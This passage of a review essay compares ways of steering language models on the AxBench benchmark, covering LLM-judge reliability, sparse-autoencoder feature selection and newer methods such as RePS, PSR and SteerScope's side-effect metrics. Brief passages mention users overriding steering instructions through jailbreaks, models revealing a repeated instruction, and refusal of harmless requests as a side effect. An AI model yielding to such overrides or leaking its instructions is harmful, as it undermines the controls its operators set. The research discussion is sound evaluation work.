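The task also suits prompting because the steering prompt instructs the model to refer to the concept, and the judge checks for that concept using the same description. LoRA and ReFT-r1 have to learn the concept from training answers, and an SAE feature may represent something different from its label.

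Wu (2025), AxBench's lead author, argues in the blog post *On representation steering* that prompting is the standard way to control a language model because developers train models so heavily to follow instructions, and that researchers should always use it as their first baseline. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention bridges can ask it to, so a steering method has to offer something more to be worth the effort, regardless of how the model learned to follow prompts.

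Wu also rejects the argument that steering vectors are worthwhile because prompts use a lot of memory. A 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the context memory in a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, and the share shrinks as the conversation gets longer. A steering vector needs less memory, but someone has to train it, store it and build it into the software that runs the model.

Prompting is a fair baseline if the benchmark is meant to help practitioners choose a method, and leaving it out would mislead them. But it isn't a competitor when a researcher wants to know whether a direction represents a concept, because a successful prompt doesn't show where the concept is inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production, but they value it as a test of whether a feature's label is right. If strengthening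 a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes what the feature does as well as when it is active.

If prompting were left out of the ranking, SAEs would still be behind LoReFT, SFT, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean. Instruction tuning may help some of these methods too, but it can't explain why one added direction works better than another on the same model.

The practical argument for prompting has limits, though. AxBench tests whether a method can make a model express a concept in response to harmless requests, and doesn't include users who try to override the steering. Wu acknowledges that prompts are vulnerable to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its instructions), especially when the aim is to suppress a concept. Yang and colleagues add that prompting offers no way to adjust the strength of a behaviour continuously. The ranking could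 be different on a task where resistance to jailbreaks or continuous control matters.

### How reliable is the judge?

All the steering scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Random errors in these ratings can average out over thousands of answers, but it would be a more serious problem if GPT-4o-mini systematically underrated some methods.

*MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of a single human annotator on 50 outputs, half of them from Wu and colleagues. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings are identical, was about 0.70. This is fairly good agreement, but the check was small.

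Human and LLM ratings can agree more closely when the concepts are more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which presents a different steering benchmark, found a correlation of 0.87 between human and LLM concept ratings on 432 outputs, and 0.95 for its most narrowly defined concepts. These correlations cover only the concept rating and come from a different judge prompt, so they support AxBench's procedure indirectly.

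The instruction rating may be the least reliable of the three. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people and an LLM judge agreed well enough on concept and fluency, but less well on whether an answer followed the instruction. In 176 cases the human rating was 1 and the judge's was 2. Many of these answers only elaborated on the wording of the request. For example, the response to "Explain a belief" was a general definition of belief. The judge accepted this as relevant, but the human raters thought it followed the instruction poorly. If AxBench's judge is similarly lenient, some methods score too high, but there is no obvious reason prompting would benefit most.

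Averages are more reliable than single ratings. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, to compare steered answers with unsteered ones. The main method's overall result was almost the same under both judges, +15.25% and +15.42%. But on the 7,200 individual comparisons, where the verdict could be either answer or a tie, the judges agreed only 59.2% of the time. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did. Small differences on AxBench, such as the 0.008 between SAE and SAE-A, are therefore too small to rely on, but the gap between prompting and DiffMean is more than 80 times as large.

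Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students to check whether the judge, GPT-4o-mini, systematically favours particular steering methods. The students tended to give some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but they found no clear evidence of such bias. The sample was too small to rule it out.

They also found answers in which the judge gave a concept rating of 0 although the concept, or something close to it, was present:

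- With a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which is the growth of muscle through exercise.
- In a calculation of a restaurant tip, a steered model replaced numbers with gold, silver and bronze medals.
- With a feature labelled "cavalry", the model was supposed to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" and started to explain a sentence about a hungry horse.
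- With a feature labelled "spain", the model wrote the comment and the printed message in a piece of code in Spanish.

These errors had little effect on the overall scores. The hypertrophy and medal answers also got 0 for fluency, and the Spanish answer got 0 for the instruction, so all three would still score 0 with a perfect concept rating. A concept rating of 2 would raise only the cavalry answer's overall score, from 0 to 1.2, because its other two ratings were 1. Four examples are too few to tell how common such errors are. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge some rated examples to make it more accurate.

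Some AxBench concepts would be hard for even a careful human to judge. AxBench takes its concepts from SAE feature labels, and some of these describe punctuation marks or function words such as "the". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* leaves such concepts out of its human study because successful steering towards them looks the same as broken text. An answer full of commas may show that the steering worked, but it will get a low fluency rating.

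GPT-4o-mini writes AxBench's steering prompts and positive training answers, and it also rates the results. *MetaSteer* mentions this overlap as a general problem in steering research. The ratings could be biased towards GPT-4o-mini's own style, but such a bias would probably help the finetuning methods and ReFT-r1 more than prompting. Those methods are trained directly on GPT-4o-mini's answers, whereas Gemma writes the prompted answers itself.

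Prompting has also come first in a test that doesn't require anyone to rate prose. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) steered models to judge how similar concepts are, by either size or kind, and compared the results with human judgements. Prompt-based methods steered the models more accurately than the other techniques and brought their answers closer to the human ones.

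## Whether sparse autoencoders lose because of how features are chosen

For each concept, AxBench steers with the single SAE feature whose automatic label supplied the concept. That label describes the inputs that trigger the feature, but steering depends on how strengthening the feature changes the model's output, and the two can be quite different. SAEs may therefore have scored badly because AxBench used the wrong features from dictionaries that contain better ones. Wu and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that label quality may limit the SAE scores.

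Their SAE-A variant doesn't settle the matter, because it also selects features by what activates them.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores that separate these roles. Both start from the logit lens, which converts a vector inside the model directly into scores for output tokens. Applied to a feature's decoder direction, it gives the tokens that the feature would promote if no later layer changed its effect. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's token list.

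The input score measures whether the feature responds to the same tokens. The calculation uses up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and takes the token with the highest activation from each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model predict tokens on the list. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researchers amplify the feature strongly. They find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

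P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. For a highly ranked token, r/V is close to zero, so P is roughly the token's probability. With a neutral opening the second term matters little, and one run of the model per feature is enough. This takes about six seconds on one GPU and needs no examples of the concept.

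One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its token list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

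Few features score highly on both measures. In a sample of 100 features per layer, high input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. Yet on the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain, the plain SAE steers better at the earlier of AxBench's two layers in each model, which is in the first half of the network. It scores 0.177 at layer 10 and 0.151 at layer 20 of the 2B model, and 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31 of the 9B model. The choice of layers therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

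### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in short steered texts. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same token list.

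Their test on AxBench avoids the circularity because an LLM judge rates the answers against the original concept descriptions. It covers 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The first five rows are their results, and the others are AxBench's published scores for the same layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
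| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench: SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench: DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| AxBench: ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| AxBench: LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| AxBench: prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, the SAE beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reaches 87% of its score at layer 20. (The paper gives 90.7%, which is the ratio to LoRA.) Averaged over the two layers, the SAE's score roughly triples, from 0.166 in AxBench to 0.508.

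But about half of this rise did not come from filtering, because the unfiltered rerun already averages 0.340. Arad and colleagues suggest that the sampled instructions or the instability of LLM judges may be responsible. They drew their instructions partly from other datasets and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. Another likely cause is that they average each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. AxBench takes the harmonic mean first, which gives the same or a lower score. The filtered scores therefore aren't comparable with those of AxBench's other methods, although the leaderboard lists them together.

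The filter also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature and the filter doesn't look for a better one. The 0.508 therefore covers only concepts whose features have a strong, predictable effect on the output, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover the full list. Some of the dropped concepts may be hard for every method, so a fair comparison would rescore the other methods on the remaining concepts.

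Within their own setup, filtering raises the average by about 50%, from 0.340 to 0.508. That is still a considerable effect, and it supports the claim that what activates a feature is a poor predictor of how well it steers.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

If labels were the main problem, SAEs whose features are easier to describe should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) tested this on 90 SAEs, trained on three models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each sampled feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure, using 100 features per SAE.

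Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs comes in the same order on both measures and −1 if every pair is reversed. They found a τ of 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was clearest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and disappeared for the densest. When they compared only SAEs of matching sparsity, the average τ was 0.165 and its confidence interval included zero, so sparsity may account for part of the overall relationship. The test also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one dictionary steer better than the others.

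Wang and colleagues then introduced another way to select features. For a predicted distribution over next tokens, they compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

over the k most likely tokens. They amplify one feature and measure how much C changes. A large change in either direction means that the feature has a strong effect on what the model predicts next. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't consider which tokens the feature promotes.

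| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Here the same researchers ran all three conditions, so differences in judging can't explain the gains. Selecting features by output score adds between 0.10 and 0.12 on each model. The new criterion adds more, but its advantage over the output score is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that it improves on the output score by 52.52% on average, while the averages in their table correspond to 41%, 37% and 13%. They also try several subsets of features and keep the best one for each SAE, which inflates the result if they use the same answers to choose the subset and to compute the final score.

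The correlation between interpretability and the improvement from selection was −0.07, which doesn't justify their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the most effective features. The improvement is a percentage of each SAE's original score, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, which left them less room for a large percentage gain. They could still steer better after selection, even with a correlation near zero.

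### Neighbouring features

An SAE may also spread one concept over several features, which is called feature splitting. A large dictionary can have separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and the word "bridge". Steering with one of them would then use only part of the concept.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they activate with and without the wanted behaviour, then add up the directions of the top hundred or more. They built 32 alternative sets, each with the top 50 features and another 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the original top 100. A few of 32 sets could do better by chance, but Liu and colleagues also found low-ranked features whose directions were very similar to that of a linear probe for the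 behaviour.

Their method therefore adds features that point in nearly the same direction as the highest-ranked ones and weights them by similarity. It improved results in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but 19 of the gains were below two percentage points.

The same experiments include a comparison with DiffMean, which is more relevant to AxBench. Liu and colleagues steered two models to change the sentiment of a text, make it less toxic, and resolve conflicts between sources of knowledge. The best SAE combination succeeded more often than DiffMean in five of the six cases. In detoxification on Llama-2-7B, for example, it reached 85.3% against 67.9%. Choosing the best of four SAE methods favours the SAEs somewhat, but with enough labelled examples and many features, SAE directions can still steer better than a plain difference of averages. Liu and colleagues didn't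 include prompting. A sum of a hundred features also no longer has one readable label, which was much of the reason for using an SAE.

A feature's neighbours, the features with similar directions in the dictionary, also affect how strongly one has to steer with it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest steering factor at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 features never reached this threshold, and the others needed factors from 2 to 10. Features with many neighbours tended to need smaller factors. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α units of one also adds about αc units along the other, so neighbours with a related meaning contribute to the effect.

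The relationship was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with a rank correlation of −0.546, and absent in the deepest layer tested in the smaller model. It predicts how features rank by factor better than it predicts the exact factor for each one. The experiment covers only refusals, and its classifier missed more than 40% of them. Even so, Khan and colleagues' results give a good reason to tune the factor separately for each feature, since a shared factor would be too weak for some and too strong for others.

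### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed both the labels and how features were selected. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They then looked for SAE features whose activity matched a tag.

For every post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If this share exceeded a threshold τ, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then compared the predictions with the actual tags using a calibrated F1 score:

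F1ᶜ = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flagged, FP the number of untagged posts it flagged, and FN the number of tagged posts it missed. π is the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 depends on this share, so scores for common and rare tags aren't comparable. The weight w adjusts each score to what it would be if every tag had the same frequency, π₀, which is set to one post in a thousand.

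Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Then w is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times. One feature finds 60 of the tagged posts and flags 20 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.67, but its calibrated F1 is 0.33. Another feature finds 40 tagged posts without any false alarms and scores 0.57 on both. The second feature therefore ranks higher on calibrated F1, because it is more reliable when it fires, even though it misses more posts. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this works well because users often leave out tags for topics a post mentions only briefly.

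They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. For steering, they clamped the feature and left the part of the hidden vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged. For each pair, they tried 20 clamping values on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions, and used cross-validation to keep the choice of value separate from the final score.

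Jørgensen and Hansen ran the pipeline on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the average overall score roughly matched AxBench's published LoRA score and was far above its SAE score. Layer 17 is an important check because they had tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven of the forums, based on how well the resulting features steered. Removing the output-score filter lowered scores only modestly, so most of the gain came from matching features to tags. SAEs with more active features per token did about as well as the very sparse ones.

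The paper's title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest and strongest baseline, still scored higher than steering on the same tags, as stated in the text.

### Testing the rebuttal

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA's score on AxBench's concepts, instead of running LoRA on the tags. AxBench's concepts include labels for punctuation and long descriptions of narrow patterns, while tags such as "alcohol" or "dinosaur" are easier to work into an answer. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the automatic labels, and a better match between label and feature can't be the reason, because prompting doesn't use the feature. LoRA would probably score higher on the tags too. The same problem affects any claim that the SAE beat DiffMean or ReFT-r1.

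Other differences from AxBench probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen used other layers and larger, sparser SAEs, but sparsity had little effect in their test. Clamping a feature rather than adding its direction probably also makes little difference, because these features are inactive on most tokens, and clamping an inactive feature to a value α is the same as adding α times its direction.

They also write that AxBench used one steering factor for all features, which would have put SAEs at a real disadvantage because the required factor varies so much. This criticism is probably mistaken. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the factor separately for every concept, and each concept has its own feature. The instructions in their code repository don't specify whether the choice is made per concept, but the paper's description is better evidence.

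A control experiment makes the criticism less important. Jørgensen and Hansen took 100 random features with their automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and steered with them using their own procedure, tuning the strength for each feature. The scores were still close to AxBench's, so tuning alone doesn't make randomly chosen features much better for steering.

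The control also helps separate the effect of labels from the effect of selection. The features chosen by the pipeline still steered better than random ones when given their original Neuronpedia labels, so better selection helps even if the labels stay the same. Some of the advantage may again come from easier concepts, since a feature that matches a popular forum topic is likely to have a simpler label than a random feature.

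### How much of the gap each cause explains

No experiment has varied labels, selection and directions separately on one fixed list of concepts, so the share of the performance gap due to each can only be estimated. On the two Gemma-2-9B sites, AxBench's plain SAE averages 0.166, ReFT-r1 0.516 and prompting 1.074. Filtering by output score added 0.168 in the experiments by Arad and colleagues and 0.113 in those by Wang and colleagues, each measured against their own unfiltered results. By this estimate, selection accounts for about 12% to 19% of the SAE's gap to prompting and about a third to a half of its gap to ReFT-r1. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, because filtering also removes difficult concepts.

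The contribution of labels is harder to quantify. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, steered answers got almost the same concept ratings as prompted ones when tags were used as labels, but clearly lower ratings when the features were random and the labels automatic. Wrong or vague labels therefore seem to explain much of the SAE's low concept rating on AxBench.

Yet the overall scores stayed below prompting's, so most of the remaining loss must come from the instruction and fluency ratings, which strong steering usually lowers. Better labels can't fix this, because the steered model already expresses the right concept. ReFT-r1 has a similar problem. It learns its direction from labelled examples but still gets less than half of prompting's score on these two sites. Poor labels and poor selection can therefore explain much of why SAEs do worse than other methods that add a single direction,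 but only a small part of why they do worse than prompting.

These estimates apply to Gemma-2 and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, but couldn't steer that model well.

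## Steering methods since AxBench and their side effects

Even with better-chosen features, SAE steering stays far behind prompting. Other researchers have instead trained the intervention directly on examples of the wanted behaviour. ReFT-r1, AxBench's best single-vector method, was trained this way and averaged 0.543, against 0.894 for prompting. Some later methods score higher than prompting. But AxBench only checks whether an answer expresses the concept, relates to the instruction and reads well. Newer benchmarks also test for side effects of steering, such as worse arithmetic or refusals of harmless requests.

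### RePS: training on pairs of answers

ReFT-r1's training makes answers that contain the concept more likely. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected that this objective was part of the problem, because developers tune chat models on preferences between answers. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), therefore trains on pairs of answers to an instruction x, where y is an ordinary answer and yᶜ contains the concept. If the concept is bridges, y might be a plain soup recipe and yᶜ a recipe that mentions a bridge.

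RePS trains the vector in two directions. In the positive direction, it adds the vector to the hidden vectors, which should make yᶜ more likely than y. It computes

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log P⁺(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log P⁺(y | x)

where P⁺ is the probability under the steered model and |y| is the number of tokens in y. Dividing by length stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they have more tokens. The weight is

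β⁺ = max(log P(y | x) − log P(yᶜ | x), 1)

where P is the probability under the unsteered model. If the log-probabilities are −40 for the plain recipe and −100 for the one with the bridge, β⁺ is 60. Training then puts much more weight on making the unlikely answer likelier.

In the negative direction, RePS removes the concept from the hidden vector:

h → h − (ReLU(h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

With the hidden vector (2.5, 4) and the direction (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). The ordinary answer should now be the likelier one, so Δ⁻ has the same form as Δ⁺ with the two answers swapped. Training minimises

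−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when both differences are large and positive.

BiPO, an older two-way method, measures each probability relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its original behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this prevents unusual behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. On AxBench's four sites, BiPO vectors average 0.19, compared with 0.72 for RePS vectors.

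The preference objective accounts for less than half of the improvement over ReFT-r1, from 0.54 to 0.72. A vector trained with the ordinary objective, but with a steering factor varied at random during training and a wide search for good training settings, averages 0.65. That is about 60% of the gain, and some of it may come from dropping ReFT-r1's requirement that the direction also detect the concept.

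A RePS vector beats prompting at only one of the four sites, layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting at both tested layers of that model. On every larger model, prompting beats all the other methods by a wide margin.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also reversed the vector to keep a concept out of the answers. For ordinary requests, a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept worked better on all the models. But when users tried to override that instruction, the vector, applied at the better of the tested layers, held up better than the prompt, and its advantage grew with model size. A plausible reason is that larger models also more closely follow the user's attempt to override the prompt. Against a second kind of attack, a long series of examples that break the rule, repeating the instruction after the user's request worked about as well as the vector, but it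 sometimes led the model to reveal the instruction.

### HyperSteer: one network for all concepts

RePS trains a new vector for each concept, whereas HyperSteer (Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one additional network, a hypernetwork, on many concepts. The hypernetwork generates a steering vector from a description of the concept and the steered model's hidden vectors. In principle, a user could therefore describe a new concept and get a vector without further training.

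At layer 20, HyperSteer scores 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scores 0.731 and 1.075, so HyperSteer leads by less than 0.02 on both models.

### PSR: imitating the effect of a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes a model's hidden vectors. They took an answer that the model had written under a steering prompt, ran the model on it with and without the prompt, and subtracted the hidden vectors token by token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering by addition adds the same vector at every token.

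Their PSR (prompt steering replacement) models let the strength vary by token:

h → h + α · ReLU(h · u + b) · z

Here z is the direction, and the learned values u and b determine how much of it each token gets. If h · u + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the first gets 3αz and the second gets nothing. A model writing a soup recipe could therefore be steered towards bridges at the start of a new sentence but not in the list of quantities.

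S-PSR does this at one layer and A-PSR at every layer. The best A-PSR model is trained to minimise the squared difference between the hidden vectors it produces and those produced under the steering prompt.

A-PSR scores higher than prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. It scores higher because its answers express the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they are also noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

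Most of the gain over a constant vector at a single layer came from intervening at every layer, rather than from varying the strength. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same kind of model with a constant strength, it scored 0.783 and 1.053 with interventions at every layer, compared with 0.311 and 0.903 at a single layer.

They also tested PSR on other tasks. A-PSR expressed character traits such as sycophancy more strongly than prompting did at equal coherence on all three models they tried. On formatting instructions, prompting did better on two of the four models, and the best PSR model was slightly ahead on the other two. The largest gap was on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting followed 85.7% of the instructions and the best PSR model 71.9%. Some of these instructions contain a detail such as the number of sections, which a single learned direction can't express. Prompting combined with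 S-PSR followed 93.1% of the instructions on Gemma-2-9B, with almost no loss of coherence.

### Vectors that change only the prompt

A steering vector usually acts on every token, including those the model generates. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds it only to the hidden vectors of the first two and last two prompt tokens, and makes no further changes while the model writes its answer. The concept still influences the answer because the model attends to the altered prompt tokens as it generates each new token.

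In a test with ten concepts, changing every prompt token gave the highest concept ratings but lowered the overall score. On Gemma-2-9B, the best overall score was 0.71 when changing the whole prompt and 0.92 when changing only four tokens.

Bao and colleagues also train the steering factor α together with the direction v, so nobody has to try out different factors for each concept afterwards. This is difficult because the model only receives their product. One training step changes the product by

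Δ(αv) = Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

If one of these terms is much larger than the rest, only the factor or only the direction learns much. Bao and colleagues worked out how the terms grow with n, the number of entries in the hidden vector. They concluded that the factor's learning rate should grow in proportion to √n and the direction's should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They also start the factor at a multiple of √n, where √n is about 45 for a vector with 2,000 entries. The remaining settings need tuning once per layer and can then be reused for all later concepts.

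Combined with a preference objective, these prompt-only vectors beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B and on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, but not on Gemma-2-9B.

### The scores beside prompting

The table shows overall AxBench scores out of 2. A dash means that none of the three papers reports a score.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-32B |
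|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.547 | 1.060 |
| RePS (one vector) | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.269 | 0.947 |
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – | – | – |
| A-PSR | – | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – | – |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | – | – | 1.102 |

For Gemma-2, the later papers reused AxBench's scores for prompting instead of rerunning prompting themselves. Small leads are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, especially since the unfiltered SAE's score roughly doubled when Arad and colleagues reran it with a different judge and averaging method. HyperSteer's lead is too small to be a clear win. The scores for each of the two largest models cover only 100 concepts.

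The prompt-only vector won on Qwen2.5-32B, but it also made the model worse at arithmetic. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models a short version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen solved 97.0% of them without steering, 93.4% with the steering prompt, 79.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.9% with a vector applied to every token. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector applied to every token reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 4.2%. Such a vector can still get a good AxBench score, because the judge doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

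### How SteerScope measures side effects

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of such side effects. It tests 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's list of 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods change hidden vectors, and the other four are LoRA, full finetuning and two kinds of prompting. In Prompt Steering, a language model writes a prompt for each concept, as in AxBench. The other kind uses the same blunt instruction for every concept, which is to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense.

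One of the 15 metrics is AxBench's concept rating, which measures how well the steering works. Eleven others measure side effects:

- Fluency, as rated by AxBench's judge.
- Five measures of ability: general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH), exact instruction-following (IFEval) and the judge's rating of how relevant the answer is to the instruction.
- Five measures of safety and reliability: the share of harmful requests that the model answers, the share of harmless requests it refuses, two scores for social bias (BBQ) and one for truthfulness (TruthfulQA).

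The last three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

AxBench compares methods at one selected steering factor. Suppose one method reaches a concept rating of 1.2 with some damage, and another reaches 0.8 with less. The first might do less damage than the second if its factor were lowered until its rating was also 0.8, so it is unclear which is better. SteerScope therefore runs most adjustable methods at 14 factors and plots a curve of side effects against concept rating for each. Prompting has no factor to adjust, so it appears as a single point.

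To put all side effects on one axis, Yang and colleagues convert each into a normalised degradation. For a metric where higher is better, this is

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

For a metric where lower is better, such as the share of harmful requests answered, the subtraction is reversed. The composite is the plain average of the eleven values. Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 2, MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and nothing else changes. Each fall is a tenth of its scale, so both degradations are 0.1 and the composite is 0.2/11, or about 0.018. Improvements count as negative values, so a gain on one metric can hide a loss on another.

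### No method beats prompting on both counts

On both models, no method that changes hidden vectors achieves a higher concept rating than Prompt Steering without a larger composite side effect. Stronger steering generally causes more side effects. Methods that train their intervention on examples tend to have a better tradeoff between concept rating and side effects than those that compute a direction from averages or take it from an SAE.

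A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score in Yang and colleagues' own runs, but it also has side effects. At its selected steering factor, it raises the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2. Its composite side effect is 0.12, which means the eleven metrics get worse by an average of 12% of their ranges. On the 2B model, it raises the concept rating by 1.20 points, with a composite side effect of 0.11.

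A smaller test used 50 concepts, all suited to ordinary text. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating more than Prompt Steering did (by 1.41 versus 1.08), but it also lowered the relevance rating more (by 0.20 versus 0.04).

A-PSR produces more of the wanted effect than the normal steering prompt, but also more of the unwanted ones, so the choice depends on how much each matters to the user. Yang and colleagues see adjustable strength as a remaining advantage of steering, because it allows stronger effects than their normal steering prompt produces. On the 9B model, however, the blunt prompt also produced such effects. In the smaller test, it raised the concept rating by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51, so A-PSR was the less damaging way to get a very strong effect.

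The position of prompting's single point could depend on the equal weights in the composite, so Yang and colleagues recomputed the composite with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, in 99.83% of draws on the 2B model and 99.92% on the 9B model, no method beat prompting on both the concept rating and the composite. These shares dropped to 88.61% and 92.07% when most of the weight fell on a few metrics. The result therefore holds for most weightings, but a user who cares about only one or two side effects might find a better method than prompting.

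Reweighting the eleven metrics can't correct for what they leave out, such as whether steering still works when a user tries to override it. Both Wu, Yu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues found vectors more robust than prompts to such attempts. Normalising by the full range also understates some losses. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scored 70% and then lost all its knowledge would have a degradation of only 0.45.

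A single composite score also hides differences between side effects. Methods that did well on one metric often did badly on another, particularly on the 2B model. Refusals of harmless requests followed a different pattern from most of the other side effects.

Some weak interventions raised MMLU scores on the 2B model. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A small random disturbance would probably have had a similar effect in both directions, so the concept itself seems to interact with the ability the test measures.

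### How the choice of factor affects the result

For each method, Yang and colleagues select the factor with the highest average overall score and use it in their tests on other languages and smaller training sets. They acknowledge that they select it on the full set of English evaluation prompts, which may inflate the selected results. AxBench avoids this by choosing the factor on one set of instructions and testing it on another. The bias can help only methods with several factors to choose from, so it can't explain why prompting does well.

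SteerScope also puts steering at a disadvantage by using the same factor for all concepts, whereas AxBench chooses one for each. Khan and colleagues found that SAE features need very different factors. If this also applies to other directions, tuning the factor for each concept might narrow the gap between steering and prompting.

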